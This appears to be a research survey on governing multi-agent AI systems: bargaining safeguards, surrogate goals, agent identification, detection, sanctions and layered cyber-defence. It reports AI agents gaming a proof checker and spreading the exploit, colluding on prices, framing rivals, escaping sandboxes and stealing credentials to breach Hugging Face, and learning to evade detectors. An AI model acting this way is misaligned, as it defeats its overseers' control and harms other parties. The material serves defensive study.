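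A conditional commitment works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides want the same agreement, but usually there are several possible agreements and each side prefers a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for changes to the agents' instructions that would help even if nobody could predict how the agents would have bargained. They call a change a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off. In symbols, if the agents would reach outcome *x* under their original instructions and *y* under the new ones, then *u*<sub>i</sub>(*y*) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) for every principal *i*, where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the value of an outcome to that principal.

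In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives raise armies. They then face these payoffs, with the first country's listed first:

| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
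|---|---:|---:|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose both countries order their representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war worth −3. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain in the same way. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other three results are unchanged. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

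Each country's order must apply only if the other gives the same one, because otherwise a country could keep its army and invade the other. The result also assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is less certain for language models, which may respond to how a game is described as well as to its payoffs.

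The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda gives another example, in which two sides that fail to agree simulate a war and honour the result. In the dispute over computing time, A and B could draw lots, with A having a 60% chance of winning the whole block. Each would keep the 10 it would lose in a real fight.

But making conflict less destructive may encourage agents to demand more. Suppose A can demand 70, which B will certainly accept, or 90, which B may refuse. If a refusal leads to a real fight worth 50 to A, demanding 90 is better for A only if B accepts more than half the time. If it leads to a simulation worth 60 to A, B needs to accept only more than a third of the time. To prevent this, both agents must bargain as if a refusal would still lead to a real fight, and each must be able to check that the other is doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to reject an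 arrangement that gives the other side a reason to raise its demands.

Another approach has agents bargain first and renegotiate if they are about to clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, design programs that replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both sides, provided both use such a program. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, their method can leave each agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely. Suppose A insists on 65 and B will concede A no more than 55. Renegotiation would then guarantee A at least 55 and B at least 35, whereas a fight would leave them with 50 and 30. The guarantee depends on assumptions about what agents expect of rivals that refuse to take part, and on agents being able to verify how a rival would have responded to other commitments.

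It may be hard to prove that an AI agent really has new goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem with token games, in which players write down moves, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they promised for that combination of moves. Others can check whether the players keep their promises. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players can also use payments.

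The later paper gives the example of a game of Chicken. If one player dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they crash and lose 9 each. If they simply agreed not to crash, daring would become safe and both would dare more often. Instead, each writes down a move, and they promise always to choose an outcome worth 6 in total but to pay an outsider 24 if both wrote "dare". Both daring would then lose them 18 in total, the same as a crash, so they have the same reasons to be careful. Before playing, they sell the right to this payment. If each dares one time in six, the payment falls due once in 36 games on average, so the right is worth about 0.67, which the players share. The sale must not affect how they play, so a third party holds the money and keeps the price secret until the game is over.

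Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. Payments between the players substantially increased how often token games could produce a safe improvement and how large the gains were. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, and the players might fight over that choice.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who could face death threats, makes herself care strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead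 of threatening to kill her, and if she refuses to pay, the sphere gets made but she survives. People can't easily change their goals like this, but developers could give an AI agent such a goal from the start.

Suppose an extortionist demands 40 and the target refuses half the time. Whenever the target refuses, the extortionist carries out the threat and the target loses 100. The table shows what changes if carrying out the threat would do no harm but the target still refuses half the time.

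| | Original threat | Harmless threat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target's loss if it pays | 40 | 40 |
| Target's loss if it refuses | 100 | 0 |
| Target's average loss | 70 | 20 |
| Extortionist's average gain | 20 | 20 |

These figures leave out what the extortionist loses by carrying out a threat. If that loss were 10 for both threats, the extortionist would gain 15 on average either way, so it would have no reason to resist the change. The target still loses 20 on average, because a surrogate goal prevents only the damage from carried-out threats.

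### When surrogate goals fail

The extortionist has to believe that the target cares about the new goal. Otherwise the extortionist will make the original threat, and the average loss will be 70 again. Baumann points out that an agent can announce the goal more easily before adopting it, since an agent that already has the goal benefits from hiding it.

The target must also keep paying as often as before. If it refuses 90% of harmless threats because it knows they are harmless, the extortionist will get only 4 on average from each and will return to the original threat. The target could make the harmless threat slightly more attractive by paying 55% of the time. The extortionist would then expect 22 instead of 20, and the target would lose 22 on average.

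Making harmless threats too attractive encourages more of them. They may already be more tempting than harmful ones because, for example, burning one's own money is less likely to bring legal trouble than hurting someone. If the target loses an average of 20 per harmless threat, it is worse off once it faces more than 3.5 of them for every original threat it would have faced.

Private information makes the right balance hard to find, and Baumann treats it as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models an extortionist that knows better than its target what each threat would cost to carry out. In the paper's example, if the harmless threat costs 10 more, the extortionist loses 5 on average by switching to it. The target could offset this loss by paying more often, but it doesn't know how much more often.

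An extortionist that wants to apply more pressure might threaten both the agent's real goal and its surrogate goal. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that allows threats of any size, such as preventing the creation of ever larger platinum spheres, so that an extortionist can make a bigger threat without also threatening the real goal. The surrogate goal must also not change the agent's ordinary behaviour. For example, an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned should not spend its principal's savings campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

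Surrogate goals become more complicated when there are many agents. If each member of a family has a different surrogate goal, an extortionist may prefer to threaten one member's life, because that pressures them all. A shared surrogate goal avoids this but may expose each member to threats meant for the others.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. An extortionist threatens either to spend money on hurting the user, for example through negative advertisements, or to burn the same amount. The models had to respond to the threat to burn money as they had originally responded to the threat to hurt the user.

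The researchers tried a simple prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method. In the three-step method, a model decides whether a threat is a surrogate one, rewrites it as an ordinary threat if so, and responds to the rewritten version in a separate conversation, where it cannot see that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse.

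The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it changed responses by at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models could reason in writing first, and by more than 10% when they couldn't.

These results come from models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that the three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or run advertisements of its own. The experiment is good evidence that a model can hold a surrogate goal. But no second agent chose which threat to make, so the experiment does not test whether extortionists would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to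 threatening it.

### Limiting the power to commit

Binding promises can help extortionists. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the attacker can guarantee the files' return.

Agents may also commit too soon and bind themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this can happen when each agent sees the other's commitment only after a delay. A waiting period before commitments take effect would give them time to withdraw, though each might still hope the other would back down first.

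Even a friendly commitment can be a mistake if others can exploit it. Hammond and colleagues mention an "Endless Shrimp" offer that some people blamed for a restaurant chain's bankruptcy. Human supervision may not catch a mistake in time. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

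Hammond and colleagues propose limiting where agents may make binding commitments and what they may commit to, and keeping people in control when the stakes are high. They also want research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. But some commitments, such as automatic nuclear retaliation, are credible only because nobody can stop them.

One possible rule would let whoever receives a commitment cancel it. If A has promised B 15 units of computing time, B would normally hold A to the promise, but could release A if both found a better arrangement. B would immediately cancel a threat from A to destroy its files. The rule would preserve most useful promises while making threats worthless. It would need an exception for commitments never to pay extortionists, since an extortionist would otherwise cancel those too. It would protect agents only from rivals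 whose developers or platforms enforced it.

Limits can also block useful changes. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people. A misaligned system might falsely claim that nobody could be reached, so developers would need an independent way to check.

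## Policing agents and punishing breaches

To enforce a rule, somebody has to identify the agent that may have broken it, record what the agent did, detect the breach, decide who was at fault, impose a sanction and hear any appeal. Suppose several companies run agents on a shared server, and one agent deletes another company's files. If any of these steps fails, the company responsible may go unpunished, or an innocent company may have to pay for the damage.

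### Identifying the agent

An agent identifier is a record that ties an agent to its developer, its deployer or anyone else responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developers and deployer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues compare them to aircraft tail numbers. They want each identifier to belong to an agent instance, which is one running copy of a model with its own user, tools and memory.

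A model's name is not enough to identify the agent that broke a rule. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a version number and a hash of their parameters (a short code computed from them). If ten companies run copies of one model on the server, investigators can't tell from the hash which company's agent was responsible.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a fuller record, which could contain the keys an agent uses to sign its actions, the parties responsible for creating and operating it, its model version and an expiry date. A signature on the command to delete the files would then show which agent sent it, unless someone had stolen the key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only specified powers, expire after a set time and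 cannot pass from one agent to another, which reduces what a thief can do with them.

An agent can carry an identifier without revealing its owner to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it when needed, much as internet providers share customers' details with criminal investigators. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that hides the owner's identity from every business and reveals it only to a lawful authority acting under due process. Such a system would let a company buy land without alerting its competitors, but would not hide the purchase from the state.

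These systems are still immature. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether they would work at scale, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

### Tracing an agent without an identifier

An agent built to do harm is unlikely to carry an accurate identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace such an agent through the company that hosts its model. The victim can see the damage but not which account caused it. The host logs each account's calls to the model but cannot tell which calls led to the damage.

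This happened in 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack which company to contact, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues' method is to plant a marker where the agent will read it. For example, a support desk might put an unusual reference code in its reply to a suspicious customer. An authorised investigator then gives the host the code and a narrow time window, and the host searches its logs for the matching account. Since an operator could filter out odd codes, the researchers also designed markers from features the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing them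 makes the agent worse at its job.

In tests, the simple codes almost always worked when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler markers still worked when someone did. The method works only if the host is honest, and it cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately.

### Keeping records

Investigators need to know what led up to a breach as well as who committed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of events, including each agent's actions, the messages it passed on and its intermediate results. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, would also record what agents read from and write to memory. Without memory records, an investigator might see that an agent deleted files but miss the false note that another agent had left for it the day before.

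Agents should not be able to edit the log. An agent with administrator rights on the shared server could delete the evidence along with the files, so the platform should keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A full log also contains the principals' business secrets, which makes it attractive to thieves.

### Finding breaches among innocent acts

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose agents on a platform perform a million acts, of which 1,000 break a rule. A detector catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent acts. It therefore raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real.

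| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As described | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches every breach | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent acts | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Followed by an independent check with the original error rates | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Checking each alarm a second time makes a large difference to the result, while catching the last few breaches barely changes it. But the second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two copies of one model reading the same log may make the same error. People would need more than 900 hours to check the original 10,940 alarms at five minutes each.

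Some breaches are hard to define. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, so matching behaviour is weak evidence of a secret agreement. Agents may also learn what triggers an alarm and stay just below the limit. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend some random audits, so that agents cannot predict when somebody will examine them.

### Deciding who is at fault

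The agent that deleted the files may have been following a careless instruction, or pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. Or an outsider may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page. Chocron and colleagues say the operator's account remains responsible for a hijacked session, although the outsider is the immediate cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. A fine might make a careless operator more careful, and retraining might correct a flaw in the model, but the outsider would still be free to hijack another agent.

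An agent can also frame a rival. In Anthropic's three-agent experiment, some agents disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Investigators should therefore rely on signed commands rather than the name attached to a file.

Sometimes several agents contribute to a harm and none is clearly to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deciding in advance which people or organisations will answer for each part of the system. Victims then don't have to wait while investigators look for one decisive act, and those named have a reason to prevent harm. However, those named may sometimes have to answer for failures they could not have prevented, and courts may divide legal liability differently.

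### Sanctions for software

A platform can take away an agent's access to particular tools or to the whole system. Idowu and colleagues describe a scale of penalties that runs from restricting an agent to low-value dealings, through temporary removal, to a permanent ban. Removing access prevents further damage even if the agent is indifferent to punishment, but the principal's customers may lose a service they depend on.

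Another sanction is the loss of a deposit. The platform takes money from each principal before admitting its agents and keeps some of it after a breach, so it does not have to pursue a company abroad for payment. Idowu and colleagues raise the problem that a developer can alter a banned model slightly and release it as a new agent. Requiring a new deposit for each new agent makes this more expensive. However, large deposits may exclude small companies.

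Retraining tries to correct the behaviour itself. Only someone who controls the model can retrain it, and they need to test the result, because the model may have learned to hide its breaches rather than stop them. If agents are still learning, designers can build a penalty into the training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing agents learned to collude. As the researchers increased the penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell almost to zero.

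A fine on the principal affects the party that chose the agent. The principal can respond by changing the agent's instructions, paying for closer supervision or switching to another model, whereas a deployed language model usually learns nothing lasting from a fine.

### How large a penalty has to be

A principal that cares only about money will compare the gain from a breach with the expected penalty. If the gain is *G*, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *S*, the breach loses money on average when *pS* is greater than *G*.

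Suppose a breach earns the principal 100 and the platform detects 20% of breaches. A penalty of 500 would cost the principal 100 on average and cancel the gain, so the penalty must be above 500 to deter the breach. If the platform detected 40%, anything above 250 would be enough. Confiscating the gain counts towards the penalty, so at 20% detection the platform could take back the 100 and add a fine of just over 400.

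False alarms complicate this because innocent principals may be punished too. With the detector described earlier and an automatic penalty for every alarm, breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment from 1% to 95%, so a penalty of about 107 is enough to deter a gain of 100. But penalties on innocent principals from 9,990 false alarms would total more than a million, while the 1,000 breaches would have gained offenders only 100,000. Automatic penalties would make sense only if each breach harmed its victims far more than it benefited the offender.

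Very large penalties have other limits. A company with 200 in the bank cannot pay a fine of 500, which is another reason to require deposits. An agent that already faces a permanent ban for a small breach has no reason to avoid a larger one, so the harshest sanctions should be reserved for the most serious breaches.

### Hearing an appeal

Mistakes are inevitable at these error rates, so platforms need a way to correct them. Anthropic observes that agents currently have no court to appeal to. A useful appeal would go to someone who took no part in the original decision, could read the log, and had the power to restore access and return money.

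In appeals, speed matters as much as accuracy. If an agent misses a one-day auction while suspended, winning its appeal a week later does it little good. The platform could suspend agents immediately when damage is continuing, but delay any fine until the appeal is over. It could charge a small fee for each appeal, refundable if the appeal succeeds, to discourage principals from automatically contesting every sanction. It should publish how often appeals succeed, because a high rate would suggest the detector or the people using it are making too many mistakes.

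### The platform as police

The platform where agents meet is the obvious choice to enforce its rules, because it keeps the logs and controls who takes part. Companies that host models are in a similar position. Chocron and colleagues note that once a host has traced a harmful agent, it can warn the operator, slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it down.

However, a platform sees only what happens on its own system. An agent that loses access to one marketplace can move to another, unless the two share identifiers and records of breaches. The platform may also be reluctant to punish a principal whose agents bring in a large share of its fees, or too eager to punish one that competes with it.

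### Fellow agents as police

Agents that use one another's work may notice a breach before the platform does. Google DeepMind saw this in a study reported in September 2026, when it asked 100 agents running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model to write proofs for 71 mathematical problems. The agents could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit.

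In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it pass off false proofs as real. Others copied the trick from the library or learned it through private messages, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents cheated readily, and another five joined them after first holding back. They had a strong incentive to cheat because each problem closed as soon as one agent had a proof accepted, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent saw that others were cheating without consequences and concluded that the warning was a bluff.

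Another 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop the cheating, although nobody had asked them to. One privately warned its peers, filed formal complaints and stopped working until somebody restored fair conditions. A second confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Several suggested better ways to check proofs.

These efforts failed because the agents had no power to act on what they found. They could not remove false proofs, block the cheats, reopen problems or impose penalties (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). The researchers did not read the complaints until after the run. The other 62 agents never noticed the cheating, so even a vote among all the agents might have come too late.

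If every agent had the power to punish, an agent racing to finish first could accuse an honest rival to reopen a problem the rival had solved. A safer design would freeze the disputed proof after a credible report, while a person or an independent checker examined it. The researchers themselves recommend graduated sanctions, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. They also argue against cutting off communication, because agents used the same channels to spread the trick and to expose it.

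The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but all the agents used one model on one kind of task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how much the task can matter. The researchers built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Agents worked on a programming problem over five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When cheating does spread, removing the first bad example quickly could prevent more harm than punishing every cheat later.

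### Rewards for reporting

Idowu and colleagues suggest paying agents a bounty for reports that turn out to be true and showing leniency to agents that confess. Competition authorities use leniency against cartels. The first company to report a cartel can escape punishment, which gives each member a reason to confess before another does. In 2016, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission.

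Rewards also encourage false reports. Suppose an agent would receive a bounty of 50 and gain another 100 from a rival's suspension, and investigators wrongly accept 5% of false reports. A false report is worth 7.5 on average. A penalty of about 8 for each rejected report would remove the incentive and still be small enough for agents with good evidence to come forward. If investigators accepted half of all false reports, the penalty would have to exceed 150, which could also deter honest agents.

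Agents could also take turns breaking a rule and reporting each other to collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may retaliate against those that report them. Keeping the reporter's name secret would help, although agents in a group of three could easily guess who it was.

### Dedicated policing agents

A policing agent has no other job, so it can watch other agents continuously and need not compete with them. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) imagines policing agents that monitor others in real time and intervene when an agent's behaviour crosses a set limit. He admits the idea is provocative, but points out that security software already detects and stops malicious programs faster than people could. He also suggests testing agents in controlled environments before release, which could teach policing agents to recognise new kinds of misconduct.

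Idowu and colleagues propose a more active role for some policing agents, which would deliberately disturb a market to see whether a suspicious pattern survived. For example, if two sellers kept matching prices even after one of them faced a sudden rise in costs, an investigator would have better grounds for suspecting an agreement.

Both works make proposals but give no evidence that policing agents succeed. In the DeepMind study, an agent assigned to check new entries in the library might have caught the first false proof. But it would have needed to understand the mathematics better than the automatic checker did and to have the authority to withdraw the proof. Stopping an attack in progress also takes technical defences as well as rule enforcement.

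### A written ban compared with enforcement

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated market ignored a written ban on collusion but responded to a ban backed by sanctions. The agents ran two firms that repeatedly decided how much to produce of each of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, sometimes with the same model running both and sometimes with different ones.

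Some firms had no rule against collusion, some had a written ban in their instructions, and some faced a monitoring program that could punish them. The program used fixed statistical tests instead of a language model. It started with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and could suspend a firm that persisted. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

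The researchers ran each version 90 times and scored collusion from 0 to 4:

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for every combination of models. The written ban had no reliable effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was higher with the ban than without it. This may have been chance, since each condition had only 15 runs.

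The threat of punishment alone was not enough to prevent breaches. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It turned down 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. A platform that copied this system should therefore expect to spend much of its time enforcing the rules.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The collusion score depended on how concentrated the market was and how far each firm specialised, and the program punished firms for the same things, so they might have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Their total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but fines may explain part of the fall. Measuring what customers paid would show more clearly whether competition increased. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge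 that agents may find ways around fixed limits, and that a market with only two firms is a narrow test.

### Applying lessons from collusion to conflict

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents colluded whether or not they had a private channel. In a run with the channel, one agent argued in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. Police who only read messages would have caught that but missed the collusion in the runs without a channel, so they also need to watch prices.

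Written bans alone probably won't prevent conflict either. An agent that can win a dispute by breaking a rule has the same reason to ignore an unenforced ban as a firm that can profit from collusion, and the DeepMind agents that cheated had also been told not to cheat.

Conflict should be easier to detect than collusion, because a company that loses its files will usually complain at once, whereas colluding firms all benefit and have no reason to complain. But sanctions may come too late. In the market experiment, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and by then an agent on a shared server could have destroyed everything its rival had built. Gradually increasing sanctions suit repeated small breaches, but serious sabotage calls for immediate suspension.

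A fine based on profits also has no obvious equivalent for an agent told only to rewrite a program in Rust. Its principal would have to pay, or tell the agent to count the fine as a loss. Investigators must also be more careful about accusations, because suspending one side in a dispute may let the other win.

Some measures against collusion could make conflict worse. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting what agents can say to one another, hiding their identities and frequently changing their partners. These steps make secret agreements harder to maintain, but they also prevent agents from clearing up misunderstandings or building a reputation. Many of the agents in Anthropic's three-agent experiment stopped fighting after they explained their instructions to one another. An auction platform might reasonably use sealed bids and ban private messages, but a shared server should let agents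 settle disputes in a channel that investigators can read.

### Police that make mistakes or abuse their power

Police can reduce the harm from mistakes by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. Idowu and colleagues suggest only closer attention after a weak signal, an audit and limits on communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only for well-supported findings. They also want people to be able to freeze the whole system in an emergency.

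Policing agents need wide powers to be effective, which makes abuse harder to prevent. A policing agent that can read every message and suspend any agent could spy on companies or remove their competitors. Anyone who hacked it would gain the same powers. Campedelli warns of new forms of surveillance and control, and suggests learning from research on what makes human policing accountable and proportionate.

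Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues restrain the enforcement program in their system by publishing the rules and possible sanctions before the market opens and letting the program impose only those sanctions. The system also records every action in a log that nobody can alter. The program could still apply the rules more strictly to some firms than to others. Chocron and colleagues similarly require hosts to check who is asking them to trace an agent, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors.

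### Police that collude with those they police

Human overseers have often grown too close to the businesses they were meant to check. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to perform. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from its seal of approval, and one study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others.

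Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who build and run agents should not be the ones who decide when to punish those agents. They also recommend outside audits and regularly rotating the overseers, whether human or AI. Rotation gives an agent less time to learn a particular overseer's blind spots, but each new overseer has to learn how the system works.

Using different models for policing and for ordinary work may also help. Suppose two policing agents each overlook 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook the same breach only 1% of the time, but two copies of one model may miss nearly the same breaches, in which case the second adds little protection.

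Outside inspectors can test policing agents by staging breaches. An agent that ignores one breach in ten has about a 4% chance of reporting all 30 staged breaches in a test. The test works only if the agent cannot tell staged breaches from real ones, so inspectors should mix the staged ones into ordinary activity. People cannot review millions of interactions a day, but they can examine the test results, a random sample of routine decisions and every permanent ban.

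## Defending systems against hostile agents

Sanctions often come too late to stop an attack, and they fail when the principal doesn't know what its agent is doing. Technical defences limit the damage an attack can do in the meantime.

Defenders can't expect to block every attempt by software that can keep trying for days. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A person who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, while agents that make 5,000 have more than a 99% chance. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the agents get in only about one time in 11, however long they keep trying. If defenders ignore half the alarms, the agents get in about one time in six.

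Persistence helped agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill break into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a column in SC Media, notes that a capable person could have found the same flaws but could not have kept up thousands of mostly fruitless actions for days. Some defences failed at both companies and others held, so the incident helps show what each layer of defence can do.

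### Layers of defence

Separate environments keep a hostile agent away from other agents and their work. OpenAI ran its test agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but the agents could all download software from the same internal service. They used that service to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that this was an ordinary failure of isolation and that it shows little about what AI can do.

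He is right that the design was weak, but the agents' cooperation also mattered. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

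Minimal permissions limit what an agent can do if it escapes or steals a password. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine. It could read information about that machine, but the system refused its wider requests. Another stolen credential allowed far more damage. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), that credential belonged to a shared account with administrator rights over several groups of machines because of an old configuration mistake.

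Authentication lets a recipient check who sent a message or published software. The agents in OpenAI's tests chose their own names on their improvised message board, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists messages from other agents as one reason they strayed from their tasks. Agents also put their own software into an internal store under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. A machine that checked the publisher's signature would have rejected the software. However, an attacker who has the signing key can forge signatures, and the agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face.

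Rate limits cap how fast an agent can act. In early July, agents sent so many requests that OpenAI's software service crashed, which a limit might have prevented. But limits on each agent would have done little to stop them from cooperating. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or only about a dozen a day each. The attack on Hugging Face averaged fewer than three actions a minute. A limit low enough to prevent that attack would also block a lot of honest work, so defenders need to watch total traffic and who is communicating with whom.

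Defenders can detect hostile agents more easily by planting tripwires, which are things that honest agents have no reason to touch. OpenAI is adding them to its research systems. A fake administrator password could serve as one. Few honest programs would try to use it, so an alarm would probably be real, whereas most alarms from a detector that watches ordinary activity are false.

Once defenders detect an attack, they can contain it by disconnecting machines, cancelling passwords or stopping the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the available measures depend on who governs the agents. A company can shut down its own agents, but on the open internet no authority controls every agent. Hugging Face could block the attacking agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down.

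The last layer of defence is to rebuild damaged systems from copies made before the attack and replace every password and key the attacker may have seen. Defenders need to know when the attack began, because a later backup may contain the attacker's changes. They also need to fix the weakness that let the attacker in, or the restored system will be just as vulnerable.

These layers work best when they don't depend on one another. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run behind two separate network controls, so that breaking one does not let the code escape. Much of this is standard advice. After Anthropic's three-agent experiment, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) recommended isolation, minimal permissions and regular log checks.

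### The July 2026 attack from the defenders' side

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What the defenders noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After its software service crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took it offline and began to rebuild it. |
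| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet the next day. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruders, who had first obtained its credentials on 11 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI shut down the test. |
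| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others it had seen. The alert of 27 June was one it saw but failed to act on. Responders traced the activity to the test and knew that agents were using the software service as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. Leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' communication.

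The rebuild of 5 and 6 July blocked the known routes of attack, but agents could still reach the shared service. On 8 July they used it to reach the internet again, and later that day they found another way to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

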